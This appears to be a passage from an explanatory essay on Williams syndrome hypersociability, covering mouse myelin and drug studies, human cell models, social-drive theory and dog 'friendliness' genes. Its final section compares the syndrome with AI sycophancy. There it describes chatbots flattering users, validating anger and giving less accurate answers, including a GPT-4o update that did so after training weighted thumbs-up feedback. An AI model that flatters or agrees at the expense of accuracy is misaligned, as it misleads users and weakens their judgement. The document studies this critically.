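The mice became more sociable. At 23 days old, pairs of them spent more time in close contact than pairs of normal mice, and at a month old they more strongly preferred an unfamiliar mouse to an object. They also seemed more anxious when no other mouse was present, keeping to the edges of an open space and avoiding the exposed parts of a raised maze. They had weaker grips and placed their paws less accurately on a ladder. This combination of friendliness, non-social anxiety and clumsiness looks a lot like Williams syndrome.

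The researchers then measured the activity of all the genes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Of the genes that were less active by one month of age, 70% were involved in myelin. This was unexpected because oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, still had their Gtf2i. The mice had fewer mature oligodendrocytes than usual but a normal number of the immature cells that develop into them. The altered neurons seem to stop some of these immature cells from maturing, but the researchers did not identify the signal.

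The remaining oligodendrocytes produced thinner myelin. It was still thin at six months, so it had not merely developed late. Myelin thickness is usually measured by the *g*-ratio, the width of the nerve fibre without its myelin divided by its width with it, so a higher ratio means thinner myelin. Signals also took longer to cross the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

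Mice missing one copy of Gtf2i in every cell are a closer match to people with Williams syndrome. They too had thinner myelin, more anxiety and a stronger social preference. Barak and colleagues also examined donated frontal cortex from people with the syndrome. It had fewer mature oligodendrocytes and thinner myelin than tissue from typical people, and 19% of the genes with unusual activity were related to myelin.

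The researchers measured 164 nerve fibres from only three people with the syndrome and 212 from four typical people, then treated each fibre as a separate observation. This makes the difference look more certain than it is, because fibres from one brain resemble each other. The mouse measurements have the same weakness, with hundreds of fibres from three animals per group. The three people were also missing the whole stretch of genes, so their thin myelin may have little to do with GTF2I.

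### Two drugs that changed the mice's behaviour

If thin myelin makes the mice sociable by slowing signals in the brain, speeding up the signals should make them less sociable. Barak and colleagues tested this with 4-aminopyridine, an approved drug that blocks potassium channels in nerve fibres, which helps signals get through but does not repair myelin. A single dose returned the mice's signal speed, accuracy on the ladder and preference for a stranger over an object to normal.

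They then tried to repair the myelin itself with clemastine, an old antihistamine that also helps immature cells develop into oligodendrocytes. After two weeks of treatment, mice with the deletion had a normal number of mature oligodendrocytes, thicker myelin than untreated deletion mice, and a normal social preference.

These experiments are the best reason to think that myelin affects the mice's behaviour rather than just changing alongside it. They are small, with 11 treated mice in the clemastine test of social preference. No normal mice received clemastine in that test, so it can't show whether the drug makes any mouse less interested in company. Clemastine is an antihistamine, which can make animals drowsy. The effect of 4-aminopyridine is a useful check because that drug works differently, but it affects signalling throughout the nervous system.

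The researchers gave the two drugs to mice lacking both copies of Gtf2i in their forebrain neurons. The results do not establish whether the drugs would have the same effect in mice with the complete deletion or in mice missing one copy of Gtf2i everywhere.

### Thicker myelin in sociable mice

A study published six years later by some of the same researchers complicates this account. Levy and colleagues removed both copies of Gtf2i from the cells that make myelin, but not from neurons. In the corpus callosum, these mice had thicker myelin than normal mice, and signals crossed it in an average of 3.9 milliseconds instead of 4.8. They also stayed longer on a rotating rod, a test of balance and coordination. They were more sociable too, with an average score of 1.82 in the chamber test compared with 1.49 for normal mice (p = .035). If thin myelin and slow signals make mice sociable, these mice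 should have been less sociable than normal.

The higher score probably doesn't come from a dislike of the object, since both groups spent roughly 120 seconds near it. The mice without Gtf2i spent about 220 seconds near the stranger, and the normal mice about 180. These times are worked back from the averages, and they are approximate because an average of ratios doesn't convert exactly into average times.

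| Where the mice lacked Gtf2i | Copies missing | Myelin | Social preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the forebrain | Both | Thinner | Stronger |
| Myelin-making cells | Both | Thicker | Stronger |
| Every cell | One | Thinner | Stronger |

Levy and colleagues also found how Gtf2i affects myelin from inside the oligodendrocyte. Its protein attaches directly to DNA that controls two other genes, Mbp and Sox10. Mbp makes a protein that holds the layers of myelin tightly together, and Sox10 turns Mbp on. Both genes became more active without Gtf2i, so the Gtf2i protein seems to limit myelin formation in oligodendrocytes, while in neurons it somehow helps myelin to form. People with Williams syndrome have less of the protein in both kinds of cell, so the two effects should partly offset each other. The thin myelin in the one-copy mice and the donated tissue suggests that the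 effect from the neurons is stronger.

Thin myelin can't be necessary for sociability in mice if mice with thick myelin are sociable too. Perhaps any large change in signal timing makes mice sociable, because brain regions that work together need signals to arrive at the right moment. The myelin explanation would then fit both cases, but it would be harder to disprove. Alternatively, losing Gtf2i may make mice sociable in some other way. Barak and colleagues themselves cite conflicting evidence from mice whose myelin had been damaged with a toxin. The mice interacted more than usual in one experiment and less in another.

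Removing Gtf2i from neurons changes more than myelin, so there are other possible routes. *Neuronal Gtf2i deletion alters mitochondrial and autophagic properties* describes neurons with misshapen mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and reports similar problems in mice missing one copy of the gene. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* reports brain scans of the mice Barak and colleagues had bred, which showed fewer fibres in several pathways. One was the stria terminalis, which carries signals out of the amygdala. Fewer fibres there would fit the unusual amygdala responses in people with the syndrome, but nobody has shown that this causes the mice's friendliness.

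### Oxytocin and the brain's own cannabinoids

Oxytocin is a plausible link because it affects social bonding in many mammals. In *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Are Dysregulated in Williams Syndrome* (2012), Dai, Carter and colleagues found that people with the syndrome had higher blood levels of oxytocin on average than typical people, and that their levels rose more sharply when they listened to music or were exposed to cold. Among people with the syndrome, those with higher levels tended to be more willing to approach others but to have poorer everyday social skills.

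This matches the mixture of eagerness and difficulty that families describe. But a correlation can't show which came first, because someone who spends the day chatting may release more oxytocin as a result. Blood levels are also an uncertain guide to what is happening in the brain.

Experiments on mice could help settle the matter, but so far they have done little. Chen and colleagues mention research in which oxytocin failed to correct the poor fear memory of complete-deletion mice. Remembering a shock is different from wanting company, so this result hardly tests whether oxytocin explains hypersociability.

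Researchers have had more success with endocannabinoids, which the body makes and which act on the same receptors as cannabis. The experimental drug JZL184 blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of them, so its level rises. Chen and colleagues report that complete-deletion mice behaved normally in social and memory tests after two weeks of daily injections. Unlike the mice in the myelin experiments, these mice lacked one copy of almost every gene in the stretch, as people with the syndrome do.

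Still, a drug can correct a behaviour without acting on its cause. Three drugs that work in quite different ways have each restored normal sociability in one or other of these strains. All three may act on the same circuit at different points. The time a mouse spends near another mouse may also simply be easy to reduce, in which case a drug's success would be weak evidence of how the missing genes increased it.

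### Neurons grown from people's own cells

Mouse neurons may not respond to the deletion as human ones do. Researchers can study human neurons by taking skin, blood, urine or tooth cells from a person with the syndrome, turning them into stem cells, and growing these into neurons. They can also grow organoids, small clumps of tissue that resemble parts of the early brain. Another method is to delete the same stretch of DNA in cells from someone without the syndrome. The edited and unedited cells otherwise share the same DNA, so differences between them are easier to attribute to the deletion.

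Chen and colleagues describe several differences in Williams syndrome neurons and the cells that produce them. Khattak and colleagues (2015) found that neurons grown from the cells of people with the syndrome took unusually long to reset after firing, because less potassium flowed through their membranes. Chailangkarn and colleagues (2016) grew neurons of a type found in the deep layers of the cortex, and their shapes were unusual in much the same way as those of neurons in brains donated by people with the syndrome. Zhao and colleagues found that the cells that produce neurons multiplied and matured abnormally in organoids.

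Adamo and colleagues (2015) compared stem cells from people with the deletion and people with the duplication, and attributed 10–20% of the abnormal gene activity in important pathways to one gene, GTF2I. The abnormalities grew as the stem cells turned into more specialised cells. *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models* links GTF2I to the growth of neurons through TRPC3, a channel that lets calcium into cells.

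Barak and colleagues found no significant change in the electrical properties of mouse neurons that had lost Gtf2i, so the slow resetting in human neurons may come from a different gene. If neurons in people with the syndrome already pass too little potassium, 4-aminopyridine might affect them differently from the mice, because it blocks potassium channels and would reduce the flow further.

Organoids can't yet test the myelin explanation properly, because most contain few or no oligodendrocytes. Chen and colleagues list adding them as a goal for future research. Cells in a dish also can't show social behaviour. These experiments show that the deletion changes human neurons from an early stage, but it is still unknown how abnormally shaped neurons lead to behaviour such as hugging strangers.

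### Reversal in adults and treatment in people

If a drug can make an adult animal's social behaviour normal within weeks, the deletion did not permanently set that behaviour while the brain was forming, and something in the adult brain must sustain it. Barak and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from 4-aminopyridine, which worked too quickly to have rebuilt anything. But the mice in the clemastine experiment were treated from about four to six weeks of age, and mice are adolescent until about seven weeks. The endocannabinoid experiment is better evidence about adults because its mice were between 8 and 16 weeks old.

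*Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior* reports that mice born with *Gtf2i* became more sociable after an injected virus deleted it. The gene therefore seems to keep affecting social behaviour after birth.

Behaviour may be harder to change in people than in mice, because a drug that altered the speed of signals in the brain would not undo what years of friendly encounters had taught an adult to expect from strangers. Teaching would probably still be necessary, and it might work better if the person were less drawn to strangers.

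Treatment based on this research is still at an early stage. In 2019, Barak hoped to run clinical trials in people with the syndrome, according to Neuroscience News' *Hypersociability in Williams syndrome result of Myelination deficits*. Doctors already prescribe clemastine and 4-aminopyridine for other conditions, so they know a good deal about the safety of both, while JZL184 is a laboratory compound. Chen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no curative treatment exists. The medicines they say have helped people with Williams syndrome treat other problems, such as anxiety (antidepressants and buspirone) and difficulty with attention (methylphenidate).

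Anyone planning a trial would also have to decide what counts as success. Researchers counted a weaker preference for company in the mice as a return to normal. A person with Williams syndrome might want less anxiety and steadier hands without wanting to like people any less.

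## What does the syndrome show about how social drives are built?

According to one theory of motivation, genes specify a small number of drives that make some things, such as food, rewarding from birth and others, such as pain, unpleasant. A general ability to learn then builds everything else a person comes to value, from a favourite café to a political cause. For example, a baby enjoys being held without being taught to, but has to learn which of the people around it is its grandmother. If social drive is one of the drives that genes specify, a genetic change could strengthen it while leaving much of the mind unchanged, as seems to happen in Williams syndrome.

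### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safe, gives a detailed version of this theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum, and begins life knowing nothing about the world. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which lie deep in the brain. Genes specify its circuits in detail. These circuits issue rewards, and the learning part learns how to get more of them. Sugar, for example, is rewarding from birth, so a child who discovers that a tin holds biscuits soon learns to want the tin.

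Social rewards are harder to explain. A man may be happy all afternoon because his sister told him his boss had praised him. He had to learn what a boss is, so his genes can't have wired that idea to a reward before he was born. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

His solution begins with crude detectors. The brainstem reacts to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and turns on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Predictors in the learning part, some of them in the amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to accompany the signal. Those thoughts can later turn it on by themselves, even when nobody else is in the room. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body, so any feeling it represents at that moment is its impression of how the other person feels. Another circuit turns this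 impression into a reward or a penalty. As a rough formula,

reward = *A* × *F* × *P*

Here *P* is how pleased the other person seems (negative if they seem upset), *F* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *A* is how much the encounter seems to matter. A friend's smile and an enemy's disappointment are therefore both rewarding. Byrnes describes a circuit rather than an equation, and doesn't claim the real relationship is a simple product.

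He thinks the same circuit could make people want to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone looks us in the eye or speaks to us, and that person is usually thinking about us at the time. At those moments, the circuit mainly rewards us for being the cause of the other person's pleasure. People in whom it responds mostly at such moments would grow up with a strong wish to be liked and a weaker tendency towards compassion.

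Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain and the crude detectors, but he calls the specific social circuits he proposes "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus they might be.

His essay discusses autism but not Williams syndrome. If we apply his theory to the syndrome, the deletion might make *F* unusually high for strangers, or make friendly attention matter more. Toddlers with the syndrome work hard for an adult's gaze, so the theory would predict a stronger wish to be liked than to give comfort. That fits the evidence that people with the syndrome eagerly seek contact but are not clearly more empathic than others. However, the theory has so many adjustable settings that it could probably have fitted the opposite result too.

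This account also allows for weak social fear. Byrnes has sketched a circuit in which an adult's presence frightens a young child by default, until the learning part predicts that this adult is safe. A genetic change could weaken this default fear instead of strengthening the reward, or do both.

### What the deletion seems to show

Sampaio, Belsky and colleagues recount in *Insights on Social Behavior From Studying Williams Syndrome* (2018) that the syndrome was once the model case of a mind made of separate innate modules, because language and face recognition seemed intact while number and spatial skills were poor. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues also thought the syndrome raised fundamental questions about modules. But these modules are systems for doing things, such as recognising a face, and a theory of drives has to explain why someone wants to do them. *Affect, Social Behavior, and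 the Brain in Williams Syndrome* comes closer to Byrnes's theory by describing a "heightened appetitive drive toward social interaction", which treats the wish for company as something like hunger.

The argument for an innate social drive starts from the small size of the deletion, which usually removes about one part in two thousand of a single set of chromosomes. People with the deletion have lower average intelligence than others but seek more company. If the wish for company were just a product of general intelligence, it should have fallen too. It must therefore depend at least partly on something else that is sensitive to genes. Many people with an extra copy of the same stretch are wary, which fits this idea, though their wariness is better evidence about fear than about social drive.

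This much seems sound, but it would take much more evidence to conclude that the deletion resets one innate circuit and leaves the rest of the brain to learn normally.

The deletion affects many genes in every cell of the body. Most people with the syndrome have trouble with spatial tasks, attention and anxiety, which shows that the change affects more than one circuit. Their language is often fluent but uneven, so "spared" is too strong a word for it.

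It is also unclear whether the important change is in the steering part. Brain scans found unusual responses to faces in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, both of which Byrnes would place in the learning part. Mice became more sociable when researchers removed Gtf2i only from excitatory neurons of the forebrain or only from myelin-making cells. Neither experiment removed the gene from neurons in the brainstem, where the theory would lead one to look.

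Byrnes could reply that the amygdala learns from the steering part. If an innate circuit rarely signals fear of strangers, the amygdala has little fear to predict and may come to respond weakly to threatening faces. This would explain the brain scan results but not the mouse results. Researchers could test the theory more directly by removing one copy of Gtf2i only from the hypothalamus or brainstem and checking whether the mice still work harder for company.

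### The same behaviour from different learning

A person can also become unusually friendly because ordinary social rewards teach them something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a child's approaches to strangers go well and 20% go badly. A good encounter is worth +1 to the child, and a bad one, with a cold stare and a scolding afterwards, is worth −5. The average approach is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the child learns to hold back. A child with a stronger social drive might find a good encounter worth +2. If the odds and the value of a bad encounter stay the same, her average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6, so she learns to approach.

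Now imagine a boy with the ordinary rewards of +1 and −5 who learns from bad encounters only a quarter as fast as from good ones. His estimate of what an approach is worth, *V*, settles around the point where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.8 × (1 − *V*) = 0.2 × ¼ × (*V* + 5)

This gives a *V* of about 0.65. He will be about as eager to approach strangers as the girl, although he gets no more pleasure from company than a typical child.

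In Kleberg and colleagues' balloon game, people with Williams syndrome gave heavy weight to losses. This is evidence against a general failure to learn from bad results, though they might still learn slowly from social disapproval, such as a frown.

Babies provide some evidence against this explanation. According to Sampaio and colleagues, eight-month-olds with the syndrome already gaze more intently at strangers' faces than other infants their age. Babies that young have had few chances to learn that approaching a stranger can go badly, so a failure to learn it is unlikely to be the reason. Slow development might partly explain the difference, since they were compared with babies of the same age rather than the same level of development. In another study, however, toddlers with the syndrome were more likely than children of the same mental age to make eye contact with an experimenter who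 had just tickled them, which makes slow development a less likely explanation, at least for toddlers.

### Karmiloff-Smith's objection

In 1995 the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues described theory of mind as relatively preserved in Williams syndrome, but she later rejected the idea that a genetic condition damages some parts of a mind and spares others. She argued that the parts of the brain become specialised as a child develops, so a small early difference can affect all later development.

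A baby who gazes at faces spends less time examining objects, which affects what the baby learns about them. Adults probably behave differently too, since people enjoy playing with a baby who smiles at them. Because each change leads to others, an adult with Williams syndrome may have a brain that has developed differently from the beginning, rather than an ordinary brain with one setting turned up. Even a skill that looks normal may work in an unusual way.

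Later research supported her view of abilities. Sampaio and colleagues note that people with the syndrome develop along unusual paths and have difficulties in several areas that researchers had thought were intact. This weakens any argument that relies on language being spared.

This objection is weaker against Byrnes's theory than against a theory of innate modules, because Byrnes also thinks that people learn nearly all their concepts. If a baby finds faces unusually rewarding, both he and Karmiloff-Smith would expect the effects to spread. It is harder to tell whether adults still have a distinct social drive, or whether development has mixed it so thoroughly with everything else that nobody could change it separately. The drugs made adult mice less sociable within weeks, which is evidence for a distinct drive. But those mice had only a few weeks to develop differently, while an adult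 with the syndrome has had decades.

Upbringing affects how people with the syndrome express their interest in others. In research on storytelling, Italian children with the syndrome used more emotional and attention-seeking language than American ones, and French children used less than either. Parents also say their children become more reserved as adults. Sampaio and colleagues suggest that being told for years that their behaviour is inappropriate helps people restrain it. Neither finding rules out an innate drive, since hunger is innate and upbringing still affects what and when people eat.

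### Children raised in institutions

Some children without the deletion behave very similarly. Sampaio and colleagues describe children who spent their first years in institutions and who readily approach unfamiliar adults, wander off without checking where their caregiver is, and seek as much affection from strangers as from people they know. Psychiatrists call this disinhibited social engagement disorder. Researchers have also linked it to growing up in poor families.

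These children show that indiscriminate friendliness alone does not prove an unusual innate drive. A child with an ordinary drive might behave this way after going without affection for a long time, just as a starving person with an ordinary appetite might eat anything. A child whose carers constantly change might also behave this way because they have had little chance to learn that some adults are safer or more dependable than others.

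Genes may affect how much living in an institution changes a child. In a randomised trial that compared foster care with staying in an institution, researchers looked at variants of two genes outside the Williams region, one of which affects the brain chemical serotonin. Children with a particular combination were the least indiscriminate of all in foster care and the most indiscriminate if they stayed in an institution. These children may be more sensitive to their surroundings, good or bad. But a later observational study failed to reproduce the finding for the serotonin gene, so it is far from established.

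Most children with Williams syndrome have not grown up in institutions, so neglect can't explain their friendliness. Their similarity to children who did grow up in institutions may also be superficial. In the small observational study, toddlers with the syndrome made more eye contact with an unfamiliar adult than with their own parent, which looks more like a special interest in the new person than a failure to tell the two apart. Researchers could learn more by giving both groups the same tests of reward and fear, such as the balloon game with smiles and coins.

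### Friendly dogs and the Williams region

Dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are, even when people raise the wolves. Science News' *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don't* describes an experiment with wolf puppies that had human company day and night and slept beside their carers. The 44 dog puppies stayed with their mothers and littermates until they were eight weeks old and saw people only briefly. The dogs were still more attuned to people, although the two groups did equally well on tests of memory and self-control. Upbringing and weak self-control therefore seem unlikely to explain the difference, and genes are an obvious candidate.

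In *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (2017), vonHoldt, Shuldiner and colleagues looked for those genes in the part of dog chromosome 6 that corresponds to the Williams region. Earlier research had suggested that this part changed under selection as dogs evolved. They tested 18 dogs and 10 captive wolves that were used to people. They measured how long each animal spent near a familiar person and near a stranger, and how much it looked at a person instead of something else, such as a puzzle box containing a treat.

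The dogs were more sociable, and some of the variation in sociability was associated with differences in the animals' DNA. According to Shepelev and colleagues, the researchers found 89 structural variants in the region, four of which were reliably linked to attention to people. All four involve mobile elements, pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into new places. Two are in or near the gene WBSCR17, and one is in GTF2I. Shepelev and colleagues place the fourth in GTF2IRD1, while later papers from vonHoldt's group place it in POM121.

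The finding attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to connect human and canine friendliness. But the study was small, with DNA analysis of only about two dozen animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists find key 'friendliness' genes that distinguish dogs from wolves* (2017). Dogs and wolves differ at a great many places in their DNA, so most variants that are more common in dogs will correlate with friendliness whether or not they affect it. The researchers controlled for species, but this left few animals of each species to compare. They also examined only one region in detail, so they could not tell whether other regions matter more. And a wolf may look at the puzzle box because it is more persistent or wants the food more, not because it cares less about people.

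### Later tests in dogs

Members of the same group tested for the four variants in a larger sample. In *Homozygosity for Mobile Element Insertions Associated with WBSCR17* (2019), Tandon, Ressler and colleagues analysed DNA from 837 dogs, and the owners or handlers of 228 of them filled in a questionnaire about the dogs' behaviour. The researchers concluded that one of the WBSCR17 insertions was the best predictor of sociable behaviour, and suggested using it to choose assistance dogs. They had also filed a provisional patent on a genetic test of this kind.

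The results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The main comparison related each of the four variants to three kinds of behaviour in six overlapping sets of dogs, making 72 tests. Five gave a p-value below .05, when chance would produce three or four on average. Two of the five went against the 2017 result. Among older dogs, and among dogs that had lived with their owners for longer, those with more copies of the WBSCR17 insertion were less sociable. The other three agreed with the earlier finding that dogs with the GTF2I insertion are less sociable.

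The evidence from assistance dogs about GTF2I is conflicting. No gene copies in German shepherd assistance dogs had the insertion, compared with 20% of copies in pet dogs of various breeds. Among retrievers, 18% of copies in assistance dogs had it, but only 4% in pets. If the insertion makes dogs less interested in people, it should have been rarer in both groups of assistance dogs than in pets.

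The WBSCR17 insertion was more common in both groups of assistance dogs, but the size of the difference among retrievers is uncertain. The paper reports frequencies of 75% in assistance retrievers and 37% in pet retrievers, but the proportions in its table give about 63% for the pets.

In *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (2024), Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues investigated what the GTF2I insertion does. It lies in a part of the gene that doesn't code for protein, 700 letters from the nearest part that does. The researchers compared brainstem tissue from three dogs with one copy of the insertion and three with none. The DNA around the gene folded differently in the two groups, but the gene's overall activity did not differ reliably. The two groups may have used one section of the gene to different degrees, but this difference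 narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

People with Williams syndrome make less GTF2I protein than usual, but the study provides no evidence that friendly dogs do. A genetic variant could change the protein's form without changing its amount, but six dogs are too few to establish this, and the similarity between the two species remains loose.

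Genome-wide searches have linked social behaviour in dogs to other regions. In *Genomic Regions Associated With Interspecies Communication in Dogs Contain Genes Related to Human Social Disorders* (2016), Persson, Wright and colleagues gave laboratory beagles a problem they could not solve and recorded how much they sought contact with a nearby person. In 190 beagles, the clearest genetic link was on chromosome 26. *Sociality genes are associated with human-directed social behaviour in golden and Labrador retriever dogs* later confirmed links between that chromosome and social behaviour in two more breeds. These studies suggest no single region controls friendliness in dogs. They don't refute the 2017 finding, because a variant that nearly all beagles share could separate dogs from wolves without explaining differences between beagles.

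Dogs may also have become friendlier mainly by losing fear. *Identification of genes associated with human-canine communication in canine evolution* cites evidence that selection acted on genes involved in making adrenaline, which prepares the body to fight or run away. *The sociability spectrum*, a review, describes another idea, that adult dogs keep some of the social behaviour of puppies. As with the hug in the supermarket, a dog that runs up to a visitor may want company more than a wolf does, or may just be less afraid.

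### Why friendliness can help a dog and endanger a person

Brian Hare, an evolutionary anthropologist at Duke University, sees the 2017 study as support for what he calls "survival of the friendliest". According to The Scientist's *Dogs' Friendly Demeanor Written in Their DNA*, he thinks the wolves friendliest to people gained an advantage when the two species began living near each other. Wolves that could tolerate people might have got more food. Later, people could choose which dogs to keep and breed, and those that liked people would often have been a good choice.

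A trait can help an animal leave more descendants without making its life better. Tandon and colleagues found that young dogs with more copies of the WBSCR17 insertion tended to be more restless when their owners were about to leave them alone. Breeders might value a dog's devotion even if it makes the dog suffer whenever its owner leaves.

A pet dog also needs much less judgement about strangers than a person does, because its owner usually decides whom it meets and when it goes home, and strangers can't cheat it out of money. Assistance dogs are an even clearer case, because programmes train them for years of work and place them with one person who depends on them. Their sociability is useful partly because people have arranged the dogs' lives around it.

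An adult with Williams syndrome has money, private messages and sexual relationships to manage, and he has a right to make choices that an owner would make for a dog. Other people can make his openness safer without controlling whom he meets. For example, a colleague might walk with him to the bus, or a shopkeeper who knows him might ask why a stranger is waiting while he takes out cash.

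## What can it tell us about AI systems that please or trust too readily?

A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan can seem a little like a person who is friendly to everyone. Comparing such systems to people with Williams syndrome is only an analogy, and researchers do not seem to have published it. Its usefulness depends on how similar the two are in their causes as well as their behaviour.

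"Too friendly" can mean too sociable, too eager for approval, or too trusting. A man looking at a used car might chat happily with the seller for an hour, tell her the price is fair when he thinks it is too high, or believe her when she says the engine is new. Hypersociability in Williams syndrome is mainly the first kind of friendliness. Some people with the syndrome also trust too readily or find it hard to say no, but someone can approach strangers without flattering or believing them. A chatbot usually has no chance to approach strangers, because the user starts the conversation.

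Research on AI has concentrated on *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is hard to identify from behaviour alone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it overlaps with politeness, empathy and rapport, which people want from a chatbot. "I can see why you're angry" may comfort one user and encourage another to send a cruel message.

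### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment that increases friendliness. The researchers collected 3,667 replies that chatbots had given to real users and produced a warmer version of each, with the same content. They then trained five language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the warmer replies. The models ranged from a small one that anyone can download to GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model.

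The original and warm models answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. On average, the warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

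The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a mention of feeling sad, or false beliefs, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | About 7 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
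| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth training increased errors more when the user stated a false belief, as one would expect if warmth makes a model more sycophantic. But sycophancy can't explain all the extra errors, because the warm models still made about seven more mistakes per hundred questions when there was no opinion to agree with. Warmth training seems to have made their answers less reliable in general, and a false belief added about four more mistakes per hundred.

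The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example of a less reliable answer. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, but a model trained to be warm might call coughing "an interesting response" and speak admiringly of the relief it can bring.

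Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth got worse only on the knowledge test. Something about the warm style therefore probably caused the errors. Telling a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

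However, the experiment changed how the models wrote and did not give them a wish for company, so it is better evidence about a warm manner than about anything like social drive. Williams syndrome also offers no clear parallel, because people with the syndrome read emotions about as well as others with similar intellectual disabilities. Their difficulty in judging people therefore need not come from their warmth.

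### When users reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 leading models of the time. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where voters had blamed the writer. On average, the models returned a verdict of not at fault in 51% of cases. This selection exaggerates the contrast, since even a fair judge would sometimes disagree with the voters, but a fair judge would be unlikely to do so half the time.

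In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford (2026), which announced a version of the research published in *Science*, adds that users became less empathetic.

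If people prefer flattery, a company that trains a chatbot on their reactions can end up training it to flatter. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o released in late April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

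During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies in several ways and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

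Some invented numbers show how a change in weighting can have this effect. Let *Q* be a reply's main score, *T* its thumbs-up score and *w* the weight on thumbs-up scores, so that

total = (1 − *w*) × *Q* + *w* × *T*.

Suppose an honest reply has a *Q* of 0.9 and a *T* of 0.5, while a flattering one has a *Q* of 0.6 and a *T* of 0.9. When *w* is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66. Raising *w* to 0.5 puts the flattering reply ahead, at 0.75 to 0.70. Training then produces a model that flatters, even though users like flattery no more than before and the main score still favours honesty.

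As with the girl's hug in the supermarket, several small changes may have combined to make GPT-4o too eager to please. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish tests showing how much each change contributed.

OpenAI also said that it had released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

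### Three possible reasons to agree

Excessive agreement in a chatbot could have more than one cause, just as hugging can. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed three forms of sycophancy, one based on warmth and a wish for harmony, one on seeking approval, and one on avoiding conflict. They borrowed these ideas from human psychology but did not claim that the same mechanisms operate in a language model.

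They wrote 948 situations in which someone puts social pressure on a model, and gave each one to Google's Gemma 2 under four sets of instructions. Three sets each described a personality that fitted one of the forms, and the fourth was neutral. The researchers then compared the model's replies and its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

The replies were hard to tell apart. A classifier that saw only the text identified the right form 57.8% of the time, and often confused warmth with conflict avoidance. But from the model's fourteenth layer onwards, a simple statistical test on its internal activity could separate the forms perfectly.

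That result seems to support three distinct forms, but the instructions also differed, so the internal activity may partly reflect which personality the model had been told to adopt. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personality instructions, using only situations designed to bring out each form, and it was still 96.7% accurate. Even then, the test may have detected the kind of situation rather than the reason for agreeing, since a situation that invites flattery differs from one that threatens to start an argument.

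Other results suggest that the forms have a lot in common. According to the paper's abstract, they rely on distinct attention circuitry (attention is the part of a model that relates words to one another), but the detailed findings show that they largely share the same components and that only the warm form also uses some specialised ones. When the researchers added the activity typical of a form to a neutral run, they reproduced 98% of the usual shift in behaviour for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same activity from a sycophantic run changed little, so the model evidently has other ways to produce the behaviour.

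If the three forms are real, only the warm one looks much like a strong social drive. Agreeing to avoid conflict resembles high social fear, whereas people with Williams syndrome tend to have little fear of others. A chatbot could therefore be too agreeable for nearly the opposite reason to someone with Williams syndrome.

### Trusting people who have cheated before

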